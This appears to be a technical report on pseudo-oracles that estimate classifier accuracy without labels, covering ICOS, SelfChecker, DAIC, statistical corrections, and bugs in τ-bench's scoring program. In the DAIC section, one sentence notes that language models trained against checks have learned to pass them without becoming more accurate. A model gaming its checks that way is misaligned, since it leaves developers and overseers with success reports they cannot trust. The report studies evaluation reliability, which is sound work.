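Guerriero and colleagues leave two alternatives for future work. ICOS could take a majority vote among the sources, or attach more confidence to a fail verdict when an output violates several invariants. A majority vote would reduce false alarms, but it would also pass an output that violates a certainly correct domain rule if the other two sources had no evidence against it. A compromise would be to fail any output that violates a domain rule, and to fail other outputs only when the other two sources both report a violation.

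### The 2023 comparison

Guerriero and colleagues tested ICOS on twelve small networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten classes from ImageNet. They trained every network from scratch, because a published network's training data might have included the test images. Accuracy on the validation images ranged from about 97% on MNIST to 52% on CIFAR-100.

The researchers repeated each experiment 30 times with a new random selection of images, such as 20,000 for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet. The pseudo-oracles judged the outputs without labels, and the researchers then used the labels to count right and wrong verdicts. They compared the pseudo-oracles with SelfChecker and with a cross-referencing oracle, in which the three networks for each dataset vote.

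ICOS ran once with plausible groups, such as the three input forms, and once with the list of classes cut in half. The table shows the results for an easy case (an MNIST network with 96.8% validation accuracy) and a hard one (an ImageNet network with 57.8%). Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Pseudo-oracle | MNIST network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| ICOS, plausible groups | 76.4%, 0.9% | 84.4%, 46.4% |
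| ICOS, list cut in half | 66.1%, 0.8% | 85.8%, 46.5% |
| SelfChecker | 83.6%, 9.6% | 82.5%, 45.4% |
| Cross-referencing oracle | 40.8%, 0.7% | 38.5%, 4.2% |

If the MNIST network performed at its validation accuracy, it would make 32 errors in 1,000 outputs. ICOS with the input forms would catch about 24 of them and raise 8 false alarms. SelfChecker would catch about 27 but raise 93 false alarms, so ICOS is more useful here.

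For 1,000 images on the ImageNet network, the same calculation gives 422 errors, of which ICOS catches about 356. It also rejects 268 of the 578 correct outputs, so only 57% of its fail verdicts are right. Its pass verdicts are more informative, since 82% of the outputs that pass are correct, compared with 58% of all outputs. A person reviewing every rejected output would have to look at over 600 images.

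The cross-referencing oracle catches far fewer errors, but about 87% of its fail verdicts on this network would be right. Its detection rate also depends on how the experimenters treated undecided votes. Guerriero's thesis, which reports the same rates for the nine networks not trained on ImageNet, explains that an output passes if all three networks disagree with one another. Counting these outputs as failures would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

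ICOS with the plausible groups had a higher F1 score than SelfChecker on only four of the twelve networks. With the list cut in half, it had a higher score on seven. ICOS's scores with the plausible groups varied less, from 0.58 to 0.81, compared with 0.33 to 0.81 for SelfChecker. ICOS with the plausible groups also gave the closest estimates of overall accuracy. These estimates can be close despite its modest F1 scores because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in the total.

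The comparison favours ICOS, however, because only its domain rules came with a hint about the true class.

### A rival with only one source

Guerriero's thesis also tests PAOC, a pseudo-oracle that doesn't appear in the 2023 comparison. PAOC also groups the classes, but it finds the groups in the training images and needs no rules from a person.

A clustering algorithm first puts similar-looking training images into clusters. PAOC then assigns each class to the cluster that contains most of its images. For MNIST, this produced the groups {4, 7, 9}, {3, 5, 8} and {0, 1, 2, 6}. Guerriero trained one network to recognise an image's group, and a specialist network for each group to tell its classes apart. The output under test fails if it lies outside the recognised group. Otherwise the group's specialist classifies the image, and the output fails if the two classes differ.

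Suppose a user writes a 7 and the network outputs 2. If PAOC classifies the image as a member of {4, 7, 9}, it rejects the output immediately because 2 is not in that group. If the network outputs 9 instead, the output passes this check and the specialist has to detect the error.

The next table gives average detection and false-alarm rates for the three networks on each dataset.

| Images | ICOS, plausible groups | PAOC |
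|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77%, 0.8% | 65%, 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66%, 25% | 76%, 14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80%, 25% | 76%, 27% |

On CIFAR-10, PAOC caught more errors than ICOS and raised fewer false alarms on all three networks, even though PAOC used only the training data and ICOS combined all three sources and had a hint about the true class. This is probably because PAOC's extra networks learn shapes and textures, while ICOS's trees test single pixels and so extract too little from the training data for the other two sources to make up the difference.

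PAOC needs several extra networks, which developers must retrain when the data change. It also inherits any mistake in the training labels, since all its networks learn from them.

### SelfChecker's missing 2%

When Xiao and colleagues introduced SelfChecker, its false-alarm rate averaged 2.04% on image classifiers and never exceeded 7.1%. In the experiments by Guerriero and colleagues, it averaged about 24% and reached 45.4% on the ImageNet network in the table above. SelfChecker's average detection rate also rose, from 61% to 83%, so it was flagging far more outputs as wrong, both correct and incorrect ones.

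Xiao and colleagues assume that the inputs the network receives in use resemble the training and validation images. Both experiments met this condition, so a change in the data can't explain the difference.

The networks of Xiao and colleagues classified between 80% and 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 63% to 70% for the later networks. Weaker networks affect SelfChecker because it chooses layers to maximise the F1 score on the validation images, and this score penalises false alarms less when a network makes more errors. A check that flags every output as wrong has an F1 score of only 0.02 if 1% of outputs are wrong, but 0.59 if 42% are.

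Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The three MNIST networks were almost equally accurate:

| Layers | Parameters | Accuracy on validation images | SelfChecker's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97,114 | 96.8% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 6,237 | 96.5% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 545,546 | 96.4% | 0.5% |

Guerriero and colleagues suggest that SelfChecker had too few features to work with in the simpler networks. This explanation fits the results better if simplicity is measured by the number of layers rather than the number of parameters, and a misleading layer does more damage when there are few others to outvote it. But three networks are not much evidence, and the pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the network with the most layers had the most false alarms.

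SelfChecker also had fewer labelled images for choosing its layers. Its CIFAR-10 validation set had 2,500, a quarter of the number Xiao and colleagues used. The setup may also have contributed. Pinconschi and colleagues found that SelfChecker's published code hard-codes settings for particular networks, including the layers to consider, which makes it easy to misconfigure for a new one.

Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that SelfChecker's low false-alarm rate will carry over to a different network.

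### What each source contributed

Guerriero and colleagues report that the data and model invariants together caught 13% of all errors on MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10, 71% on ImageNet and 72% on CIFAR-100.

The paper doesn't specify whether these invariants caught that many errors on their own or only after the domain rules had removed some. The first reading fits the other results better. If the invariants were tested only on the errors the domain rules had missed, their results would depend on which rules were used. ICOS's total on CIFAR-10 changes by 21 points between the two sets of rules, but the paper gives only one figure per dataset for the invariants. The paper also states that the domain rules contributed most in every case except CIFAR-10 with animals and vehicles. That can't be true under the second reading, because the domain rules would have caught only the 10 points by which ICOS's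 total on ImageNet exceeds 71%.

On this reading, we can work out from the published rates how ICOS would perform without its domain rules. Its false-alarm rate would stay the same, because those rules couldn't raise any false alarms in the experiment. The table uses the plausible groups and averages over three networks per dataset.

| Images | Full ICOS, detection | Data and model invariants, detection | False-alarm rate of both | SelfChecker, detection | SelfChecker, false-alarm rate |
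|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77% | 13% | 0.8% | 79% | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 58% | 25% | 81% | 29% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 81% | 71% | 40% | 83% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 72% | 25% | 88% | 25% |

Without the domain rules, ICOS would lose 64 of its 77 points on MNIST. On photographs it would lose only 8 to 10, mainly because the other invariants reject so many outputs that they catch most errors anyway.

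The last two rows show that SelfChecker outperformed ICOS's automatic invariants. On CIFAR-100, SelfChecker caught 88% of errors and the data and model invariants caught 72%, with the same false-alarm rate. On ImageNet, SelfChecker caught more errors and had a lower false-alarm rate. Adding the domain rules to SelfChecker would have been informative. In this experiment they could only have raised its detection rate, with no new false alarms, and the combination might well have beaten ICOS.

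Guerriero and colleagues suggest using SelfChecker and ICOS together. They also recommend SelfChecker for the first releases of a system, while the team is still learning how people use the system, and ICOS once the team knows enough to write domain rules.

### Why checking in sequence hides overlap

ICOS stops at the first violation, so it attributes each error it catches to a single source. Suppose a network makes 100 errors. Thirty violate only a domain rule, 10 violate only a model invariant, 30 violate both, and the other 30 go undetected.

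| Order of checks | Credited to domain rules | Credited to model invariants | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain rules first | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Model invariants first | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The verdicts are the same whichever order the sources are checked in, but the model invariants appear almost worthless in one order and appear to be the main source in the other. A developer therefore can't use counts by first violation to decide which source to drop.

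An ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure what each one adds, would settle this. The experimenters would run all three checks on every output and record every violation. They could then calculate both rates for each source alone, each pair and all three together. This would require no new training, since none of the checks is trained on the others' verdicts.

A fair ablation would also compare the combinations at the same false-alarm rate. Removing a source can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged, so a drop in detection doesn't prove that the source was worth having. For example, instead of adding pixel rules, a developer could lower the number of votes needed from the random forest's 100 trees to fail an output, and accept the same number of extra false alarms. The pixel rules are useful only if they catch more errors than the lower threshold would.

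The experimenters used perfect groups, which makes any combination that includes the domain rules look better than it should. The rules would need a separate test in which users choose the groups.

### Swapping two labels

The strongest argument for adding a second source is that the two may fail for different reasons. To test this, Guerriero and colleagues swapped the labels of two digits in the training data but did not change the operational images. Because the pixel rules and the forest also learn from the swapped labels, only the domain rules are likely to expose the resulting errors.

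They tested three swaps on the eight-layer MNIST network because SelfChecker had worked well on it. Whether the domain rules catch the errors depends on whether the two swapped digits belong to the same group. The three forms accept {0, 3, 6, 8, 9}, {1, 4, 7} and {2, 5}, and the other set of rules separates 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

| Digit written | Output after the swap | Verdict with three forms | Verdict with the split at 5 |
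|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | fail | fail |
| 7 | 2 | fail | fail |
| 5 | 6 | fail | pass |
| 6 | 5 | fail | pass |
| 6 | 8 | pass | pass |
| 8 | 6 | pass | pass |

The results followed this pattern. When 2 and 7 changed places, ICOS with either set of rules estimated the network's accuracy much better than SelfChecker did. When 5 and 6 changed places, ICOS got worse with the split at 5, because both digits are in the upper half. When 6 and 8 changed places, ICOS failed with both sets of rules and did as badly as SelfChecker.

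Any two digit classes make up about a fifth of MNIST, so a pseudo-oracle that misses a swap between them overestimates accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. Of the 45 possible swaps, the three forms can expose 31 and the split at 5 can expose 25. Each grouping can't expose swaps between digits in the same group, which often look alike.

These experiments support using domain rules more than combining sources. The data and model invariants contributed almost nothing to detecting the swap, and a pseudo-oracle made only of the three forms would have exposed the same two of the three swaps.

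Guerriero and colleagues call this kind of change label shift, but the term usually means that some classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. For example, 7s might rise from 10% to 40% of the digits. The network would still recognise a 7 as well as before, and its overall accuracy would change only because it reads some digits better than others. Swapping 2 and 7 instead changes the correct answer for the same image, while the classes stay about equally common.

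Domain rules would have no special advantage under ordinary label shift, where class frequencies change but a 7 still looks like a 7. The pixel rules and the forest would still apply, and the domain rules would still catch only errors that cross a group boundary. ICOS's success with swaps therefore doesn't show that it can handle label shift. A swap could happen in practice if, for example, a software update reordered a list of class names.

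### DAIC

In DAIC (DNN Assessment and Improvement Cycle), Guerriero and colleagues use a pseudo-oracle to decide when people should label new inputs. The network runs for a while, the pseudo-oracle judges its outputs, and the share that pass serves as an estimate of accuracy. If that estimate is too low, people label a sample of the new images. The developers add these to the training data, retrain the network and release it again.

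The rule for starting the labelling has two conditions, and either one is enough:

- estimated accuracy < accuracy measured before release − 0.05
- estimated accuracy < 0.80

The first network had an accuracy of 0.861 before release, so an estimate below 0.811 would start the labelling.

Guerriero and colleagues compared SelfChecker with a pseudo-oracle that uses the same three sources as ICOS, including the three input forms. They ran an eight-cycle experiment on MNIST five times. They started with only 1,000 training images and gave the network 1,000 unlabelled digits in each cycle. From the fourth cycle on, they swapped the labels of 2 and 7 in the operational data.

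| Cycle | True accuracy with SelfChecker | SelfChecker's estimate | True accuracy with three sources | Three-source estimate | Did the three-source estimate start labelling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.825 | no |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.868 | 0.700 | 0.678 | yes |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.861 | 0.726 | 0.693 | yes |
| 6 | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.781 | 0.725 | yes |
| 7 | 0.695 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.850 | no |
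| 8 | 0.692 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.851 | no |

SelfChecker's estimate never fell below the accuracy measured before release, so nobody labelled any images and the network's accuracy stayed at about 70% to the end. The three-source oracle marked 147 more outputs as wrong in cycle 4 than in cycle 3, while the number of real errors rose by 160. People then labelled 500 images in each of cycles 4, 5 and 6. For cycle 7, the developers trained the network only on those 1,500 images, and its accuracy rose above the original level.

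The result is impressive, but the test was favourable. Of the three swaps in the ICOS experiments, 2 with 7 is the only one that both sets of domain rules can expose. The digits 6 and 8 both come through the same form, and the three-source oracle would probably have missed that swap, as SelfChecker did. DAIC's pseudo-oracle also had the same perfect forms as ICOS.

In the first three cycles, when nothing was wrong, the three-source oracle came closer than SelfChecker to triggering unnecessary labelling. Its estimates were only 0.014 to 0.022 above the labelling threshold, compared with about 0.07 for SelfChecker. It later triggered one unnecessary round of labelling, in cycle 6 of one repetition, when the network had already recovered to more than 0.80.

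An earlier simulation in Guerriero's thesis shows how the data invariants can cause such an alarm. ICOS judged the outputs, and people labelled a simple random sample when its accuracy estimate fell too far. By cycle 7 the network's accuracy had recovered to 0.838, but ICOS estimated it at 0.741 and started another round of labelling. Guerriero attributes the underestimate mainly to the data invariants and to how he had built the training set.

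By then the training set contained images from before and after the swap, so some 7s were labeled 2 and others 7. Pixel rules learned from this mixture can contradict correct outputs. After Guerriero removed the old images, accuracy rose to 0.879 and ICOS's estimate to 0.839. The domain rules did not need to change because they did not depend on the training labels.

A pseudo-oracle therefore needs maintenance whenever the network gets new training data. If developers retrain the network but keep the old pixel rules and forest, those checks will compare the new network with the old network's behaviour.

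Guerriero and colleagues hope to automate more of the cycle by retraining the network on the pseudo-oracle's verdicts instead of human labels. This would be much riskier than using the verdicts to call for help. A fail verdict indicates that an output is wrong but usually not which answer is right. A network trained to satisfy its checks may also learn to pass them without becoming more accurate, as language models have done with physical constraints and majority votes.

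### Outputs that are numbers

The published tests of ICOS and DAIC cover only image classifiers. Guerriero and colleagues plan to apply DAIC to driving, where a network outputs a steering angle or an amount of braking instead of a class. They would have to change the invariants but could keep the "any violation" rule.

Domain rules are the easiest to transfer. In one of their examples, the output fails if the speed limit is 50 km/h, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the network outputs a command to accelerate. Read literally, this rule would pass the same command at 60 km/h, so a usable version would have to cover every speed from 50 km/h upwards. It would also check how the output affects the whole car, which a rule about permitted classes can't do.

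The pixel rules and the forest are harder to adapt, because the test "the output differs from the predicted class" has no exact counterpart for angles. A steering angle that is off by a tenth of a degree is wrong but harmless in practice, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as an error.

Xiao and colleagues faced the same problem when they tested SelfChecker on driving networks. They measured the difference between the predicted and true angles for each validation image, fitted a gamma distribution to these differences and counted the largest 5% as errors. They set a similar threshold for the activity in a layer and treated unusually rare activity as a sign of an error. Each predicted angle can then be classed as right or wrong, so SelfChecker can handle it as before.

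The same method could give ICOS a model invariant for steering angles. But it would count the worst 5% of outputs on the validation images as errors, so a very good driving network and a very bad one would have the same number of errors on those images. Developers who want the verdicts to reflect danger would need to use knowledge of the road to set a fixed limit, such as the largest deviation that keeps the car in its lane.

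Some recent methods for language models already combine two of the sources. One lets an external tool override the model's most frequent answer, which adds a domain check to a signal from the model itself. As with the input forms, the tool is useful because its errors have different causes from the model's.

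## From verdicts to an estimate of accuracy

A developer can estimate a network's operational accuracy by counting the outputs that pass, as DAIC does. The count can be far off even when most verdicts are right, or almost exact when hundreds are wrong.

### How misses and false alarms add up

Let e be the network's true error rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The pseudo-oracle fails a share D of the wrong outputs and a share F of the correct ones, so the share of all outputs that fail, q, is:

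q = D × e + F × (1 − e)

Someone who reads q as the error rate is off by:

q − e = F × (1 − e) − (1 − D) × e

The first term on the right is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. The network looks less accurate than it is when false alarms outnumber misses, and more accurate when there are more misses.

Kurban and colleagues prove the same identity for their physical constraints and point out that it is exact for any fixed set of outputs, with no statistical assumptions. It implies that the accuracy estimate can't be too high if the check catches every error, or too low if the check raises no false alarms. Correct domain rules therefore give an upper limit on accuracy, even if they miss most errors.

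The two kinds of mistake cancel when e = F / (F + 1 − D). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that judges other models' answers, accepting 30% of the wrong ones and rejecting 10% of the correct ones. The share of answers it accepts matches a model's accuracy when that accuracy is 75%, but is too high for worse models and too low for better ones. Differences between models also look smaller than they are. Models with accuracies of 60% and 90% would score 66% and 84%, so a 30-point gap would look like 18 points.

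### What ICOS's rates imply

Guerriero and colleagues published D and F for each pseudo-oracle they compared, along with each network's accuracy on the validation images. The next table shows the results of putting these values into the formula for two of the networks. The percentages were calculated for this report and are not results from the paper.

| Pseudo-oracle | Implied accuracy, MNIST network A (validation accuracy 96.5%) | Implied accuracy, ImageNet network H (validation accuracy 57.8%) |
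|---|---|---|
| ICOS, plausible groups | 96.5% | 37.6% |
| ICOS, list cut in half | 97.1% | 36.9% |
| SelfChecker | 92.1% | 38.9% |
| Cross-referencing oracle | 97.8% | 81.4% |

ICOS with the plausible groups estimates network A's accuracy almost exactly, but this is partly luck. In 20,000 outputs with 700 errors, it would miss about 151 errors and raise about 145 false alarms. Nearly 300 verdicts would be wrong, but the estimated number of errors would be off by only 6. At these rates, misses and false alarms cancel when accuracy is 96.6%, which is very close to the network's own. If the network's error rate rose to 20% and the rates of misses and false alarms stayed the same, ICOS would estimate accuracy at 83.7% instead of 80%.

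For network H, ICOS's missed errors and false alarms would cancel out only at an accuracy of about 25%. In 2,000 outputs, ICOS would miss about 132 errors, far too few to offset 536 false alarms.

The paper's own measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy over 30 repetitions. Guerriero and colleagues plot it for all twelve networks and report that ICOS with the plausible groups came closest on all three MNIST networks, and that SelfChecker did slightly better on network H. The same calculation for every network gives the order they describe. But they also write that ICOS with these groups "shows always low values" of this error, which is hard to accept for an estimate about 20 points too low.

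The true gap for network H was probably smaller, because the network's accuracy on the validation images differs from its accuracy on the operational images. The F1 score depends on D, F and e, so we can calculate the error rate on the operational images from the published F1 scores. For network H it was about 51%, which makes the true accuracy about 49% and ICOS's estimate about 34%. That estimate is 15 points too low, while the forecast from the validation images was only 8 points too high, so a developer would have done better to use the forecast than the pseudo-oracle for this network.

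### The 2020 experiment

In his 2020 workshop paper, Guerriero used an early version of the three-source scheme to estimate the reliability of LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes digits. He drew 20,000 test images from a pool of 39,500, counted the fail verdicts, and compared the result with the true labels. He did this five times and tested a cross-referencing oracle of three networks in the same way.

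| Pseudo-oracle | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources | 92.0% to 92.6% | 96.0% to 96.2% | 3.8 points too low |
| Cross-referencing | 98.5% to 98.6% | 95.9% to 96.1% | 2.6 points too high |

In the first repetition, the three-source scheme gave fail verdicts to about 1,560 outputs although only 800 were wrong, so at least 760 of those verdicts, nearly half, were false alarms. The cross-referencing oracle missed at least 520 of 820 errors. Here too, outputs on which all three networks disagreed passed, which raised the accuracy estimate.

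Guerriero's early scheme kept every pixel rule with a confidence of 0.99, even if few training images supported it. When he and his colleagues later tried that setting with ICOS, the detection rate was about 84% and the false-alarm rate about 4%. With these rates, the formula gives an estimate of 92.8% for a network that is 96% accurate, close to the 2020 scheme's average of 92.3%. Rules with little support can therefore account for nearly all of the underestimate.

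Guerriero prefers the three-source result, although it was further from the truth, because underestimating reliability is safer than overestimating it. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release a system. In a cycle like DAIC's, however, underestimates lead to unnecessary labelling.

### Choosing a threshold so that the mistakes cancel

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, deliberately make false alarms and missed errors cancel out. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), gives a fail verdict to every output whose confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold on labelled validation images so that the number of fail verdicts equals the number of errors.

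Suppose a network gets 40 of 1,000 validation images wrong. The confidence threshold is set so that the 40 least confident outputs fall below it. If 25 of those are wrong, the 15 false alarms and 15 missed errors cancel out. The network then runs on new, unlabelled images, and the share of outputs below the same threshold is the estimated error rate. If the new images are blurred, confidence drops and the estimated error rate rises.

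ATC is not designed to judge single outputs well, but its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across damaged images, newly collected versions of old datasets, and unfamiliar subgroups of known classes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the right threshold for the new images may differ from the old one, but the old one usually worked well in their experiments.

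### Correcting the count

If D and F are known, there is no need for the mistakes to cancel, because solving the first formula for e gives:

e = (q − F) / (D − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to turn the number of people who test positive for a disease into an estimate of how many have it. For network H, ICOS's q is 0.624, and (0.624 − 0.464) / (0.844 − 0.464) gives back the error rate of 0.42.

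*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction needs D to be larger than F. When the two are equal, the verdicts contain no information about e. When they are close, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. For network H, D − F is 0.38, so an error of one point in q becomes an error of 2.6 points in e.

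D and F are themselves estimates from labelled outputs. Lee and colleagues derive the resulting uncertainty, which in the notation used here is:

variance of e = [ q(1 − q)/n + e² × D(1 − D)/m₁ + (1 − e)² × F(1 − F)/m₂ ] / (D − F)²

Here n is the number of outputs the pseudo-oracle judged, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs among the labelled ones. Suppose a developer has 1,200 labelled outputs from network H, the size of its validation set, and ICOS judges 2,000 new ones. The 95% margin on the corrected error rate is then about ±8.7 percentage points. Labelling 1,200 of the new outputs and counting the errors directly would give ±2.8 points. For network A, with 2,500 labels and 20,000 judged outputs, both approaches give about ±0.7 points.

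So the correction saves little or no labelling here. Its advantage is that a developer can reuse old labels each week as new outputs arrive. With ICOS, these should not be the validation labels, because its random forest learned from those images and will appear more accurate on them than it is.

### Language models as judges

Most recent work on the correction deals with language models that mark other models' answers. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with known error rates gives a more precise result than human labels alone. They also propose a way to divide a fixed number of human labels between correct and incorrect answers. People first label about ten of each to estimate D and F roughly, then label more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

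*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the items in each pair are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly called 61 of 70 similar pairs similar and wrongly called 3 of the other 94 similar, so D = 0.871 and F = 0.032. If the model called 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%.

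If the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula would give a negative number, which the study replaces with zero. The study estimates the false-alarm rate from only three mistakes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, it recalculates its results 10,000 times with slightly different values of D and F. It also states that it assumes both rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs, the assumption that worries users of the correction most.

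Reusing one set of labels for several models requires a similar assumption, that the judge is equally good at spotting errors from every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this judge invariance. Language models share some errors, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

### When the rates change in use

The correction can go badly wrong, as the label swap shows. Suppose a pseudo-oracle built only from data and model invariants has D = 0.80 and F = 0.05, and the network misreads 40 of 1,000 digits. The pseudo-oracle fails 80 outputs, so the corrected error rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4%, which matches the true rate.

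If the labels of 2 and 7 are now swapped, the pseudo-oracle still fails the same 80 outputs, because nothing it checks has changed. The corrected error rate stays at 4%, but about 23% of outputs are now wrong. The detection rate has dropped from 80% to about 18%, and this drop can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

Lee and colleagues claim that the correction stays unbiased when the new data differ from the labelled data. This can be true only if the change leaves D and F the same. If a model gets more questions wrong, and its new errors are as easy to detect as its old ones, q rises and the correction adjusts accordingly. But the correction can't account for new errors that the judge is unable to detect.

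### Labelling a few of the new outputs

A small number of current labels solves this problem. The simplest method is to label a random sample and count the mistakes, but a good network makes few errors, so most of the labels go to outputs that were correct.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo developed DeepEST in 2021 to find more errors with the same number of labels while still estimating accuracy. It starts with a random image. At each later step, it usually picks images flagged as risky by signals such as low confidence, but sometimes picks at random. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compares it with seven other sampling methods, five of them new.

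One of the new methods, simple weighted sampling, picks each image with a probability πᵢ proportional to 1 minus the network's confidence. A plain count of errors would then be far too high, so each error counts for less the more likely its image was to be picked:

estimated error rate = (1 / nN) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of images in use, n is the number labelled, and zᵢ is 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 digits, 900 with a confidence of 0.99 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. With 200 labels, an error on a low-confidence digit adds 0.06 percentage points to the estimate, and an error on a high-confidence digit adds 2.45 points.

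If 30 of the doubtful digits and 10 of the confident ones are wrong, the true error rate is 4%. The sample will contain about 49 errors, compared with 8 in a random sample. But about two-thirds of the time, it will contain no errors among the confident digits, and the estimate will be close to 3%. With one such error, the estimate rises to about 5.5%. The estimates average 4% over many samples, but hardly any single sample gives that figure.

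The published results show the same pattern. The table gives the number of errors among 200 labelled images, averaged over three networks per dataset, with confidence as the signal.

| Images | Random sample | Weighted sampling | DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6 | 69.8 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.3 | 106.9 | 108.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.0 | 143.6 | 136.4 |

These are large gains for a developer who wants errors to retrain on. For estimating accuracy, most of the methods did about as well as random sampling, and DeepEST did worse. Another new method, which picks a cluster of images and then an image within it, had the largest outliers, caused by errors made with high confidence. Random sampling was also the most dependable. Its estimates were best at the largest budget, 800 labels, for all nine classifiers, while the estimates from confidence-weighted sampling were best at that budget for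 only five. These results give little reason to replace random sampling if the only goal is to estimate accuracy, although Guerriero and colleagues describe the new methods as better than the old ones in almost all settings.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use a few labels is to keep all the verdicts and use the labels to measure how far off they are. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for any quantity that a model can predict cheaply and people can measure expensively. For an error rate, let vᵢ be 1 if output i fails and 0 if it passes:

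estimated error rate = (share of fail verdicts among the unlabelled outputs) + (1/n) × Σ (zᵢ − vᵢ)

The sum runs over a random sample of n labelled outputs. Suppose a pseudo-oracle marks the network's output as wrong for 8% of 20,000 digits. For another 500 digits from the same period, it marks 42 outputs as wrong, but people label them and find 21 errors. In this sample the verdicts overstate the error rate by (42 − 21)/500, or 4.2 points, so the estimated error rate for the 20,000 digits is 3.8%.

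The method doesn't require D and F, and it stays unbiased however bad the pseudo-oracle is. Bad verdicts only make the result less precise. They can even make it less precise than the labels alone, a weakness of the original method that *PPI++* (2023) fixes by giving the verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

estimated error rate = (errors in the labelled sample / n) + λ × (fail rate among unlabelled outputs − fail rate in the labelled sample)

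Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the verdicts. We can calculate how useful λ is from the published rates. The table shows the variance of the estimate as a percentage of the variance from labels alone, assuming a very large number of unlabelled outputs.

| Verdicts | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| ICOS on MNIST network A | 44% | 39% |
| SelfChecker on MNIST network A | 167% | 74% |
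| ICOS on ImageNet network H | 120% | 85% |

With the best λ, 500 labels plus ICOS's verdicts estimate accuracy as well as about 1,275 labels alone on network A, but only as well as about 590 on network H. This equivalent number of labels is probably a fairer measure of a pseudo-oracle than the raw count, because it doesn't improve when the pseudo-oracle's mistakes happen to cancel out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same estimator to compare automatic metrics by the human work they save.

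The labels must come from the same inputs as the verdicts. Otherwise prediction-powered inference becomes biased, a flaw that Lee and colleagues criticise. A developer who has only old labels must therefore use the correction and assume that D and F haven't changed, but one who can get new labels doesn't need this assumption. After the swap of 2 and 7, a random sample of 100 digits would contain about 23 errors and 8 fail verdicts, enough to show that something had gone badly wrong.

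### Planting defects to test the checker

A developer can also estimate D and F by planting errors. They can take correctly read digits, replace each output with another digit, and count how many of the changed outputs the domain and pixel rules reject. As with the physical constraints, the result depends on which errors the developer plants. Checks on the network's scores are harder to test this way, because a changed output no longer matches those scores.

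Planted defects are more useful for finding bugs in the checker. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) tested the scoring program of τ-bench, a benchmark in which language-model agents serve customers by changing records in a database. The program passes an agent if the final database matches the one a reference solution produces and the agent's replies contain the required text.

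Chen wrote eight checks for the scoring program. Five are invariants. For example, scoring must not change the database, and scoring twice must give the same verdict. The other three use cases with known verdicts. An agent that accomplishes nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling must both pass.

To test these checks, Chen planted 21 faults of seven kinds in three scoring programs, two from the benchmark and one written for the study. Of the 63 combinations, 57 behaved differently from a sound program, and the checks detected 54 of them without raising a false alarm on the sound version. The three misses were the same fault in each program, which makes the program hide its internal errors. The check for this fault can run only after it detects such an error, so it recorded "not applicable". Chen notes that a summary by kind of fault would have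 hidden these misses, because the checks caught at least one fault of every kind. Because Chen invented the faults, 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown ones.

The checks also apply to a real bug. The benchmark's program finds the right answer by resetting the database and running the reference solution, but it never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in the benchmark's own software, which doesn't look at the database again. Chen's software scored each run a second time after the run ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself and passed an agent on the database test that had only said goodbye.

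Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 runs on a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No run changed from fail to pass, so the faulty scoring had produced no false alarms, but it had missed most failures. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Success, faulty scoring | Success, corrected | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
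| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 30% |

The agent that ranked first under the faulty scoring was actually third. The table also shows why judge invariance matters. The faulty scoring detected 16.6% of the four agents' combined failures. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with that single rate would put DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's failure rate at 12% instead of 36%, and Qwen3.8-Flash's at 87% instead of 47.5%.

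Chen's method did not transfer to another benchmark, built independently of τ-bench, so these checks are not ready for use on any scoring program.

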